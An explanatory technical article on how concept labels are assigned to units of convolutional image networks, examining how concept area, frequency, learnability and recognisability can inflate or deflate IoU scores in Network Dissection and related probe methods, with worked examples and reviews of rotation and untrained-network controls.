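# Concept difficulty and learnability as confounds in concept labels for neural network units

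## How a unit gets a concept label, and how an easy concept could mislead

Concept labelling is a way of describing what happens inside a neural network that processes images. A researcher picks one small component of the network, called a unit, and runs the network on pictures in which annotators have marked concepts such as beds, wheels and striped surfaces. The researcher then names the unit after the concept its activity matches best, for example "bed unit" or "wheel unit". Researchers have used these labels to compare networks, explain individual predictions and edit computer-generated pictures.

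All of this assumes that a unit's label reflects what the unit does. But some concepts may be easier to match because they cover more of the image, appear more often or have cleaner annotations. An easy concept could then become the label for units that do nothing in particular with it. Ease would be a confound, raising a unit's score for a concept that the unit doesn't serve to detect.

### Units and activation maps

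Most of this research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass a picture through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one number, its activation, at each position, and these numbers form a coarse grid over the picture called an activation map. Activations are high where the picture contains the pattern the filter responds to. Researchers call one filter's output, or channel, a unit when they study it on its own. AlexNet, an early CNN used in much of this work, has 256 units in its fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5), each with a 13-by-13 activation map.

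Training does not label a network's units with concepts. A network that learns to tell bedrooms from kitchens receives only pictures and scene labels, yet some of its units seem to respond to lamps or beds. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had crowd workers name the units. The workers looked at the 60 image segments that activated a unit most strongly, wrote down the common theme and marked the segments that did not fit it. Labelling a large network this way takes a lot of work.

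### Network Dissection, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the crowd workers with a probe dataset, a set of annotated pictures separate from the training data. The method runs each picture through the trained network once and scores each unit on segmentation, the task of outlining every bed (or wheel, or patch of sky) in a picture. It needs no further training.

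Bau and colleagues assembled their probe dataset, Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), from five existing collections. It has 1,197 concepts in six categories. They merged synonyms so that each concept corresponds to an English word, and kept only labels with at least ten samples. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) report that Broden has over 60,000 images and that only 682 of its concepts have pixel-level masks. Scenes and textures are labeled for the whole image.

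| Category | Concepts | Average number of image samples per concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The average colour thus has about 1,500 times as many samples as the average scene, because an algorithm gave every pixel in the dataset a colour name. (The rows add up to 1,376 and not 1,197. The surplus of 179 lies entirely in the four categories with pixel masks, so the likeliest explanation is that some words occur in two of them, for instance as both an object and a part.)

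The procedure then sets a threshold for each unit. It gathers the unit's activations at every map position in every picture and finds the value T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Because each unit has its own T, a unit with generally weak activations is active on the same share of positions as one with strong activations. On a 13 by 13 map, that share is less than one position per picture on average, so a typical unit is inactive on many pictures and active on a few patches in others. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, explains that a looser threshold ties units to general concepts such as colours and large regions. It shows two units that respond to paintings and to horses at 0.5%, and for both of them "brown" becomes the best match once the threshold is loose enough.

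A 13 by 13 map is much coarser than an annotator's outline of a bed, so the procedure enlarges the map to the resolution of the annotations. It uses bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. The unit's active region is the set of pixels where the enlarged map is at least T.

The score for a unit k and a concept c is the intersection over union (IoU):

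IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| ÷ Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the active region of unit k in picture x, L(x) is the mask of concept c in that picture, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The procedure adds up the pixels over all pictures before it divides, so one large bed can affect the score more than several small ones. The sums include only pictures with at least one label from the same category as c, because the five source collections do not all have the same kinds of annotation.

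A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the label of the one with the highest IoU.

Suppose the probe dataset has ten pictures of 40 by 40 pixels, and a unit's activation map has 10 by 10 positions. The unit then has 1,000 activations across the dataset, and the top 0.5% is five of them. Suppose each of these five enlarges to a patch of 16 pixels (real interpolation would give a smoother outline). Nine of the pictures are photographs of rooms with object labels, and four of the patches fall in these. The fifth patch falls in the tenth picture, a close-up of striped cloth that has a texture label and no object labels.

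| Concept | Pixels in its masks | Pixels shared with the unit | Pixels in the union | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed | 200 | 48 | 216 | 0.222 |
| Pillow | 40 | 8 | 96 | 0.083 |
| Wall | 4,000 | 8 | 4,056 | 0.002 |
| Striped | 1,600 | 16 | 1,600 | 0.010 |

The unit's active region for the three objects is 64 pixels, because the cloth picture is excluded from the sum. Three quarters of that region lies on beds, but the score is only 0.222 because the unit is inactive on 152 of the 200 bed pixels. "Bed" and "pillow" both pass the 0.04 threshold, but the unit is labeled only "bed".

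A results page from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, lists a conv5 layer in which 99 of 256 units pass the cut-off and cover 61 different concepts. Units 74 and 19 both have the label "car", with IoUs of 0.19 and 0.05. Six units have the label "tree", with IoUs between 0.04 and 0.06.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the IoU cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and unexplained. Two regions of equal area reach that score when they share about 8% of their pixels. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off only by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks but does little to justify the label of any one unit. The paper also takes the best published examples, which have an IoU of 30%, to mean that unit and concept match only to 30%. That is somewhat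 harsh, because regions of equal area with that score share 46% of their pixels.

In a later version of the method, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) changes the threshold to keep the top 1% of activations. It also takes the concept masks from a segmentation network instead of human annotators, so a label records agreement between a unit and another model's output.

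### Trained probes and concept activation vectors

A trained probe is similar to a unit label, but it uses the activations of a whole layer instead of a single unit. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict a label from a layer's activations h. Fitting the classifier's weights W and b does not change the network. Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer and use it to find out whether a given part of a network contains any information about some factor. They also warn that a probe with too many input features may overfit, which would make its accuracy meaningless.

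Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used trained probes to study concepts. To study "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then fits a linear classifier that separates their activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues then measure whether a small step along that direction raises the network's score for "zebra", and report the share of zebra pictures for which it does. They note that a random collection of photographs also yields a CAV, so they repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and reject a concept if its results are inconsistent.

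For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi's method learns one weight per unit and combines the thresholded maps of the whole layer into a single predicted mask. A single-unit label is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. An easy concept could mislead the two approaches in different ways. A trained probe's parameters can learn the concept from the annotations. Network Dissection has no such parameters, but it chooses the best of 1,197 candidate concepts for every unit, which favors a concept that scores well with almost any unit.

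### What a high score can come from

Suppose the invented unit responds to wide, pale, horizontal surfaces in the lower half of a picture. It would be active on beds in photographs of bedrooms and could get exactly the score in the table. The label "bed" would then correctly describe the overlap but not what the unit responds to.

The worry about ease is more specific than this general gap between overlap and function. A unit's score depends on both the unit's active region and the concept's masks, so a high score can come from the unit's function, the ease of the concept, or both. Someone who concludes from a high score that the unit serves to detect the concept is crediting the score to the unit alone. The case where both contribute may well be common. For example, a wheel unit may really help a network to recognise cars, while wheels are also round, compact and frequent. The conclusion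 that the unit serves to detect wheels would then be true, but the score would overstate the evidence for it.

The score alone does not show which case applies. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the related objection that overlap does not show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept. Bau and colleagues themselves raised the issue in 2020, when they asked whether a unit that activates on trees reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role.

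### Three kinds of ease

"Easy" can mean at least three things here, and they lead to different expectations about which concepts get units.

Matching ease is how readily the masks and the scoring rule give a concept a high IoU because of its area, frequency or shape, whatever the unit does. For example, Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention that an enlarged map may sit a few pixels away from its true position, and such a shift lowers the IoU much more for a door handle than for a bed. In the 2020 version, a segmentation network draws the masks, so matching ease also depends on how well that network segments each kind of concept. Its mean IoU is 54.2% for materials, 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. Even a unit that tracked an object perfectly would score lower wherever the mask was wrong. If matching ease decides the labels, the same concepts should appear as labels in networks with quite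 different training, and even in untrained networks. The labels should also change when a researcher alters the threshold or the masks.

Learnability is how well a classifier trained on the annotations predicts a concept in pictures it has not seen. It depends on the number of examples, the consistency of the annotators, and the visual variety of the concept. A concept can be harder to learn than the classes it is meant to help explain. Learnability directly affects trained probes and CAVs, because they learn from the annotations. It can affect Network Dissection only indirectly, either because inconsistent masks lower the score that any unit can get, or because a concept that is easy for a classifier to learn is also easy for the network to learn during its own training. If so, more units should be labeled with concepts that have many consistent examples, even among concepts of equal area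 and frequency.

The last kind of ease is whether a person looking at a unit's pictures can recognise and name what they have in common. It can affect labels before any scoring, because Broden contains only things with English names, and again when human raters check the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues note that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which is difficult to name, or the leg of a wooden stool, which is too specific for Broden's vocabulary. If recognisability decides the labels, they should cluster on things with everyday names, and a unit whose pattern has no name should get either no label or the label of a nearby concept that has a name.

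A concept can be easy in one of these senses but not in another. People easily recognise stripes, but Broden's label for "striped" covers the whole image, so a unit that is active on only a few stripes gets a very low score, such as the 0.010 in the table.

### Artefact or real cause

A concept's ease can also influence labels in two ways. It may create a measurement artefact, inflating the scores of units that have nothing to do with the concept. Or it may affect what the network learns, so that easy concepts get more units because the network has developed more detectors for them.

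Frequency could affect both what a network learns and how its units are scored. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues considered two explanations for why some objects get units and others do not: that the objects are the most frequent ones, or that they are the most useful for telling scenes apart. Both could be real causes. A network that sees more beds in training, for example, has more chances to learn about them. But if beds are common in the probe dataset, their masks also cover more pixels, and that can change any unit's IoU. The two frequencies are hard to separate because the 8,220 annotated pictures in which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues counted objects came from the same 205 kinds of place as the network's training pictures. An object common in one set was therefore probably common in the other, and a correlation between frequency and labels would fit either explanation.

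To test whether a concept label is an artefact or reflects what the network learned, a researcher can keep the probe dataset and change only the units. The researcher can use units with no learned function, such as those of an untrained network, or randomly rotate the layer's activation space, as Bau and colleagues did in 2017. If the label is an artefact, it should still appear after the change. If it reflects learning, a network trained on a different task should develop units for different concepts, and switching off a unit should harm the network's performance on the classes that depend on its concept.

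Even if ease turns out to be a real cause, a list of accurate labels can still mislead by under-representing difficult concepts. A network may spread a difficult concept over many units, none of which passes the 0.04 threshold alone. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses groups of units that represent a concept jointly. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

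## What the overlap score allows for concepts of different size and frequency

Network Dissection applies the same cut-off of 0.04 to every concept, but the score a concept can reach depends on how many pixels it covers. Some concepts cannot pass however closely a unit tracks them, and others can pass even if a unit tracks them fairly loosely. A concept can cover few pixels because it is small in each picture or because few pictures contain it, and the calculation does not distinguish between these two cases.

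### The ceiling and the chance level

Let q be the share of pixels on which a unit is active, and f the share that the concept's masks cover, both counted over all the pictures in the sum. If the two regions have a share i of the pixels in common, then

IoU = i ÷ (q + f − i)

The overlap i can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, so the highest possible score is

IoU (ceiling) = min(q, f) ÷ max(q, f)

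A unit that has nothing to do with the concept will still overlap with it by accident. If the two are statistically independent, the overlap is qf, and

IoU (chance) = qf ÷ (q + f − qf)

Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, so q, the fraction of pixels where the unit counts as active, is about 0.005 for every unit (interpolation changes it a little). A concept can then pass the overlap threshold of 0.04 only if f, the fraction of pixels it covers, is between 0.0002 and 0.125. The overlap score expected by chance never exceeds 0.005.

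| Share of pixels the concept covers (f) | Ceiling | Chance score | Share of the unit's active pixels that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 | That share as a multiple of chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | cannot reach it | – |
| 0.0002 | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 4% | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 7.7% | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 11.5% | 12 |
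| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0049 | cannot reach it | – |

The fourth column is the unit's precision, p. When the unit's region and the concept have equal areas, IoU = p ÷ (2 − p), which gives the earlier figure of about 8%. The required precision is even lower for smaller concepts.

The last column shows the opposite trend. To pass the threshold, a unit needs 200 times the chance overlap for the smallest eligible concept, but only 8 times for the largest. Suppose a unit's active pixels are ten times as likely as other pixels to lie on carpets, which cover 5% of the dataset, and also ten times as likely to lie on cushions, which cover 0.1%. Its IoU is 0.048 for carpets and 0.008 for cushions. In this clear example of matching ease, the association is equally strong for both concepts, but the unit is labelled a carpet detector.

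Smaller concepts can also be easier. If 10% of the unit's active pixels lie on each concept, the IoU is 0.09 for cushions and 0.009 for carpets. Which concept has the advantage depends on whether units of a given kind tend to have similar precision across concepts or precision that is a similar multiple of chance, and the formula doesn't determine that.

The cut-off is at least eight times the chance score, so accidental overlap is a poor explanation for labels. Later experiments with random activations test this directly. Correlated features are a more serious problem. If sky covers 8% of the pixels, a unit is labeled "sky" once about 65% of its active pixels lie on sky. A unit that responds to pale areas at the top of outdoor photographs could plausibly reach that percentage.

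The ceiling also gives some good units low scores. If wheelchairs cover 0.1% of the pixels, a unit that is active on every wheelchair pixel is also active on four times as many other pixels, because its threshold always keeps the top 0.5%. Its IoU is therefore 0.2. A unit for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels could get the same score with only a third of its active pixels on the concept.

### How the active share shifts

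The threshold gives q = 0.005 over the whole probe dataset, but the sums for a concept run only over pictures with annotations in its category, where q may be higher or lower. For any q, only concepts with f between q/25 and 25q can pass. In the worked example with ten pictures, q was 0.0044 across the nine rooms and 0.01 in the picture of striped cloth. "Striped" covered that whole picture, so its score of 0.010 was the highest it could get.

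The same rule changes f. An average texture in Broden has 140 pictures, about 0.2% of the dataset. But if each texture picture has one texture label, an average texture covers about 2% of the pixels in the sum, because there are only 47 textures. The rule does not raise f for colours, because Bau and colleagues gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. The average colour therefore covers 9% of all pixels and has a ceiling of 0.055, and a colour that covers more than 12.5% cannot pass. A looser threshold raises q, and with it the ceiling for large concepts, which may explain why "brown" became the best match for the painting and horse units only when the threshold was loose.

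Later versions of the method favour different concepts. In 2020, Bau and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.04 but doubled q to 0.01. This made concepts that cover up to 25% of the pixels eligible, and the same cut-off was now four times the maximum chance score.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce pictures instead of classifying them. For each pair of unit and concept, they chose the threshold that maximized the information shared by the unit's active region and the concept's mask, as a fraction of the total information in the two. Letting q vary removes the ceiling, and the best matches were much closer. One unit reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables and another reached 0.29 for sofas.

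The IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the concept. One comparison of scene types counted a unit if its IoU was above 0.05 and it agreed with the concept's mask on more than 75% of pixels. If a concept covers a tenth of the pixels and an unrelated unit is active on a tenth of them, the unit's expected IoU is 0.053 and its expected agreement with the mask is 82%, so it passes both tests.

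### Coarse maps and small or thin objects

The ceiling formula assumes that a unit's active region can have any outline, but the region comes from a coarse grid. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16, a deeper CNN than AlexNet, have 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel block of a 224 by 224 picture. Suppose for simplicity that each active position enlarges to exactly one block.

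A lamp post 4 pixels wide and 112 pixels tall covers 448 pixels. The seven blocks it runs through cover 1,792, so a unit active on exactly those blocks gets an IoU of 0.25 in that picture. A compact object of nearly the same area, 21 by 21 pixels, can contain a whole block, and a unit active on only that block gets 0.58. For a door handle of 6 by 6 pixels, the IoU is at most 0.14. These numbers are approximate because real interpolation makes the outlines smoother and somewhat larger or smaller.

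Misalignment further lowers the scores of small objects relative to large ones. If a region of the right size and shape is four pixels too low and four too far to the right, the IoU is 0.85 for a 100-by-100-pixel object and 0.22 for a 10-by-10-pixel one.

Fong and Vedaldi found some evidence that resolution matters in practice. A late layer of GoogLeNet, another CNN, has 7-by-7 maps and segmented concepts worse than VGG-16 did, while an earlier layer with 14-by-14 maps did better than VGG-16. The two GoogLeNet layers also compute different features, so resolution may not fully explain the difference.

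Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, found the opposite ordering for human body parts, with later layers generally giving the best results despite their coarser maps. She attributes this to body parts being fairly complex concepts. Coarse maps lower the score for small things, but a layer with better features can make up for it.

If a large concept covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5% must miss at least 95% of the concept. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single units for "dog" and "train" had an IoU of zero in many pictures of those objects, often because no activation there passed the threshold. The score for the whole dataset doesn't show these failures, since a few strong matches can account for most of that score.

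### Two attempts to correct for size

Fong and Vedaldi tried to allow for concept size when they trained weighted combinations of units. In their loss, the quantity that training minimises, each concept pixel has the weight α and each background pixel the weight 1 − α, where α is 1 minus the concept's average share of a picture. If a concept covers 1% of the picture on average, a missed concept pixel adds 99 times as much to the loss as a false alarm. With equal weights, training could favour an empty mask, because it would be right on 99% of the pixels.

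These weights overcorrect. A predictor with accurate probabilities minimises the loss by marking every pixel where the concept's probability is above its average share. For the 1% concept, this includes pixels with only a 2% chance of belonging to it. The masks become far too large, which lowers the IoU.

Schwalbe confirmed that the method's average scores for object parts were below 0.05, and pointed out that an all-white mask, which marks every pixel of every picture, can achieve such scores. In the ceiling formula, this mask has q = 1, so its IoU is f. Fong and Vedaldi sum only over pictures that contain the concept, which removes the penalty for rarity but also any penalty for false alarms in other pictures. A mask that contains no information would therefore pass the Network Dissection cut-off for any concept that fills more than 4% of the area of those pictures.

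The trained combinations were still better than the best single unit for most concepts, but in AlexNet's conv5 they did worse for about 24%. Fong and Vedaldi traced these failures to concepts with very few training pictures, mostly between 10 and 100, and to concepts that covered on average less than 1% of the picture. Having few training pictures makes a concept harder to learn, and covering a small area makes it harder to match, so either can cause a low score from this method.

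Schwalbe replaced the weighted loss with the Dice loss, which is 1 minus the ratio of twice the overlap to the summed areas of the two masks. If a concept covers 1% of the image, an all-white mask, which marks every pixel, has a Dice loss of 0.98. This is close to the worst possible value of 1, so training moves away from such a mask. She also changed the optimiser, the batch size and the learning rate. The scores for parts improved considerably, so the earlier low scores had reflected the training procedure at least as much as the network.

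She then tested whether the networks represent near and distant people differently. She trained predictors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes, and scored them separately on people of different sizes in the image. The scores differed between sizes, but by no more than she expected given that IoU penalizes errors more heavily in small objects. She concluded that the representation is mostly independent of size. If that is right, the same internal representation of a leg gets a lower score when the leg is small. However, her masks are rough, because she drew them as lines and dots from skeleton annotations. Her predictors also combine all the units of a layer, so the result applies to single-unit labels only by analogy.

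### Segmentation networks as annotators

A GAN can generate thousands of images, too many for human annotators to outline the objects in them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues instead drew the masks with a segmentation network trained on the annotated scene dataset ADE20K. The network recognises 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. A concept outside this list can't become a label, and a concept that the network segments badly is less likely to become one.

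In a check of the labels on a GAN that generates living rooms, crowd workers described the 512 units of one layer. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method found a confident label for 154 of these. For the other 47, people agreed on what the unit showed, but no concept reached an IoU of 0.05. One of these 47 units was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmentation network has no class.

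Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels. The five failures help show how a concept's size affects its label. For one unit, people who saw its 20 most active pictures called it "sofa", while the method, which counted pixels over 1,000 pictures, called it "ceiling". Neither label is clearly wrong, because the unit's strongest responses were mostly on sofas, but over the larger sample it was active mostly on ceilings.

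Segmentation networks can also detect things that aren't there. An older GAN trained on bedrooms had units with labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building", because the segmentation network mislabeled its distorted pictures. Bau and colleagues removed these labels by leaving out the units whose most strongly activating pictures looked least like real photographs.

The 2020 version widened the vocabulary to 1,825 concepts, but unevenly. Bau and colleagues split each of 335 object classes into top, bottom, left and right halves, and counted each half as a part. As a result, 1,340 of the 1,452 parts are halves of objects that the network could already segment. Each of these objects therefore supplies five candidate labels, one for the whole object and four for its halves.

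Their results allow a crude comparison between how well a network segments each category and how often units match it. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, units matched 12 of the 25 materials (48%), 51 of the 335 objects (15%) and 22 of the 1,452 parts (1.5%). The segmentation network also did best on materials, as expected if units tend to match concepts that are easier to segment. But it segmented parts slightly better than objects, and units matched parts far less often. The categories also differ in area, frequency and the fineness of their vocabulary, so this comparison is weak evidence either way. A proper test would relate the number of units matching each individual concept to the concept's pixel share, number of pictures and segmentation score.

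### Concepts that match no unit

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors in the original study, only about a quarter of the annotated concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units have the label "airplane". The paper treats both facts as evidence against the idea that networks store human concepts in single units.

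Some of the three quarters of concepts without a matching unit may simply cover too few pixels to reach the cut-off. Broden admits any concept with ten samples. Suppose that 20,000 of its pictures have object labels. An object that appears in ten of them and fills a fifth of each then covers 0.01% of the pixels, and its overlap score cannot exceed 0.02. It would have to fill at least 40% of each picture to reach the cut-off even in theory. When a concept cannot reach the cut-off, the lack of a matching unit is not evidence about the network. How many of the unmatched concepts this affects depends on their individual pixel shares.

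The surplus of aeroplane units is harder to interpret. Aeroplanes are compact and often appear against a plain sky, which makes them easy to match on a coarse grid. They are also useful for recognising airports and runways, so training a network to classify scenes could produce several units for them.

### Do the detectors detect?

A unit passes the cut-off by matching a concept's masks in one dataset. Even if its IoU is low, its activation can contain a good deal of information about whether a picture shows the concept. Bau and colleagues tested a unit labelled "airplane", with an IoU of only 0.09, on ImageNet, a collection of pictures with one main object each. They used the unit's peak activation in each picture to separate two aeroplane classes from the other objects. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate on aeroplanes and the rate of correct rejections on everything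 else, was 85.6%, where 50% is chance.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, reached a much more negative conclusion from similar tests. They recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 pictures that it had classified correctly. For each unit, they looked for the class and threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of the class's pictures that pass the threshold minus the share of other pictures that do. The best unit had an informedness of 0.91 for Monarch butterflies, but they report that over 99% of the pictures above its threshold were not Monarchs.

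The two figures are less contradictory than they look. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other pictures passed the threshold. But only 1,241 of the 721,536 pictures show Monarchs, and 9% of the rest is about 65,000. Even if every Monarch passed, about 98% of the pictures above the threshold would show something else. The reported figure therefore mostly reflects how rare the class is. The unit's balanced accuracy is at least 95%, well above that of the aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues present as a success. The two groups disagree largely about what a unit must do to count as a "detector".

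A stricter threshold does not make the unit's label accurate. For another Monarch unit, 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed Monarchs, but these were only 5% of all the Monarch pictures, and 72 Monarch pictures did not activate the unit at all. Someone who saw only the top pictures would greatly overestimate how reliably the unit responds to Monarch butterflies.

Gale and colleagues also re-tested 49 units from VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet. Network Dissection had labelled all of them "bus", with IoUs between 0.04 and 0.17. The re-test used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. Every unit had a higher average activation for pictures of buses than for other pictures. But buses made up less than 60% of the 100 pictures that activated each unit most, and nine units had no buses in their top 100.

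| Network and training task | Units labelled "bus" | IoU of the best-matching unit | Buses among that unit's 100 most active pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 0.15 (two units) | 45 and 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 0.17 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 25 | 0.11 | 0 |

In VGG-16, units with a higher IoU generally had more buses among their top pictures, so the score did reflect specificity to some extent. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, it was a poor measure of specificity. The unit with the highest IoU had no buses in its top 100 pictures, while one with an IoU of 0.08 had 58. The test is demanding, since buses make up only 0.3% of the pictures and an ImageNet picture with a bus in the background counts as a false alarm. But a unit that responds more strongly to 100 other pictures than to any of 300 pictures of buses is not a bus detector in any ordinary sense.

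Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, made testing on new pictures part of the labelling. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer of a scene classifier, they compared the objects in pictures that activated it strongly with those in pictures that activated it weakly or not at all. They then labelled the neuron using a reasoning program rather than Network Dissection. The program searched about two million classes from Wikipedia for the description that best separated the two groups. They downloaded pictures for each label from Google Images and measured how often each neuron responded to its own label's pictures (the target rate) and to those of all other labels (the non-target rate).

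| Label | Share of pictures the description sorted correctly | Target rate | Non-target rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crosswalk | 99.4% | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Building | 99.7% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Central reservation | 98.6% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 99.9% | 16.0% | 39.1% |

The original score barely predicted which labels would hold up. "Dishcloth and toaster" fitted the first set of pictures nearly perfectly, but among new pictures, the neuron responded to other things more than twice as often as to pictures matching the label. A label counted as confirmed if the neuron responded to at least 80% of the matching pictures, however often it responded to others, so "central reservation" passed although the neuron responded to most other pictures too. Dalal and colleagues then tested the 20 confirmed labels on held-out pictures. Activations were statistically significantly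 higher for matching pictures for every label except "building".

The response rates need some caution. Dalal and colleagues define a response as at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. But they also report that 91% of the held-out crosswalk pictures reached this level and that the average activation was only 4.17, which can't both be true. Their figures would fit if any activation above zero counted as a response. In that case a high non-target rate is less damaging, because many of those responses may be weak. For crosswalks, the average activation was clearly higher for target pictures (4.17) than for the rest (0.67), but for buildings the two averages were close (2.08 and 1.81).

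The poor result for "building" may also be partly because buildings are so common. The non-target pictures for that neuron included those for "skyscraper" and "road", many of which presumably show buildings. If so, some of the apparent false alarms were correct responses to the concept.

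## Labels given to rotated, untrained and random units

Testing a unit on new pictures shows how specific it is, but not how often a unit with no role of its own would get a label anyway. Researchers measure that by scoring comparison units the same way as real ones. They make these units by rotating a trained layer, leaving a network untrained, or shuffling a trained network's weights.

### Rotating a trained layer

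Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on a randomly rotated version of AlexNet's conv5 layer. The activations of the layer's 256 units at each map position form a vector, and they multiplied every such vector by the same random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 original units, with weights typically around 1/16 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.

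The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors (distinct concepts that label at least one unit) than the original. If concepts lay along most directions in activation space, the rotated units would have matched about as many concepts as the originals, though not necessarily the same ones. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

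A linear trained probe does equally well before and after. Suppose a probe predicts "bed" from w·a + b. On the rotated layer, the weights Qw give the same prediction for every picture, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix:

(Qw)·(Qa) = wᵀQᵀQa = w·a

The new weights also have the same length as the old ones, so the result holds even if training penalises the sum of squared weights. Every concept is therefore exactly as learnable from the rotated layer as from the original. The rest of the network can also adapt to the rotation. Zhou and colleagues froze AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy on scenes rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

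The rotation also leaves the probe dataset unchanged. Each concept keeps its masks, area and frequency, and each rotated unit is still active on 0.5% of positions. If the ease of matching a concept alone determined the labels, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original, but it matched far fewer. Most of the matched concepts must therefore depend on how training aligned the units, which is strong evidence that the labels are not mere artefacts.

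The 80% figure is less informative about any particular label. It counts distinct concepts, so it would also fall if many rotated units were given the same few easy labels. For example, fifty units labelled "sky" add only one to the count.

It is also unclear why some labels remain after rotation. Rotated units still combine learned activations, so if many of the original units respond to trees, many weighted sums of them will too. The label "tree" could therefore remain either because the network learned a lot about trees or because trees are easy to match.

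Rotation also makes activations less sparse. The conv5 layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is often exactly zero where its pattern is absent, while a weighted sum of 256 units is rarely zero. The IoU depends only on which positions are in the top 0.5%, but sparsity can affect which positions these are. A sparse unit's strongest activations may come from one kind of pattern, while those of a sum may come from several. A stricter test would compare real units with other directions that are equally sparse.

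The rotation test gives another example of how top pictures can mislead. Zhou and colleagues compared the best original unit with the best rotated one for five concepts, and the original usually matched the concept better. For heads, the rotated unit's top pictures looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the original's.

### Layers without a ReLU

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, linked the result of the rotation test to the ReLU. They showed that a linear change to a ReLU layer's inputs can be matched by a linear change to its outputs only if it reorders the units, multiplies each by a positive number, or does both.

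Rotating the inputs to a ReLU can change its outputs in a way that no linear map of the original outputs can reproduce. In a layer of two units, for example, the ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) and (1, −3) both into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees counterclockwise, the outputs become (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). No linear map can turn (1, 0) into both. The ReLU therefore distinguishes the directions of individual units from other directions.

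Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet, this time measuring the fraction of units that pass the cut-off. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a ReLU at the end of each block of layers, the fraction fell with rotation, as in AlexNet. It stayed about the same in a second ResNet-50 that they trained without that final ReLU. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that also lacks an activation function at that point.

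In the last two networks, a real unit was no more likely to get a label than a random direction. The labels may still describe the overlap correctly, but they are not evidence that the network represents the concept with that unit rather than some other direction. Both networks also had far fewer labelled units. The modified ResNet-50 still classified 76.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so having few labelled units does not mean that it was poor at recognising images.

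These results limit how far the AlexNet result generalises. A researcher who labels units in a layer without a ReLU can't cite the 80% drop as support. However, the results don't isolate the role of sparsity, because removing the ReLU removes both the special status of single units and the zeros in their activations.

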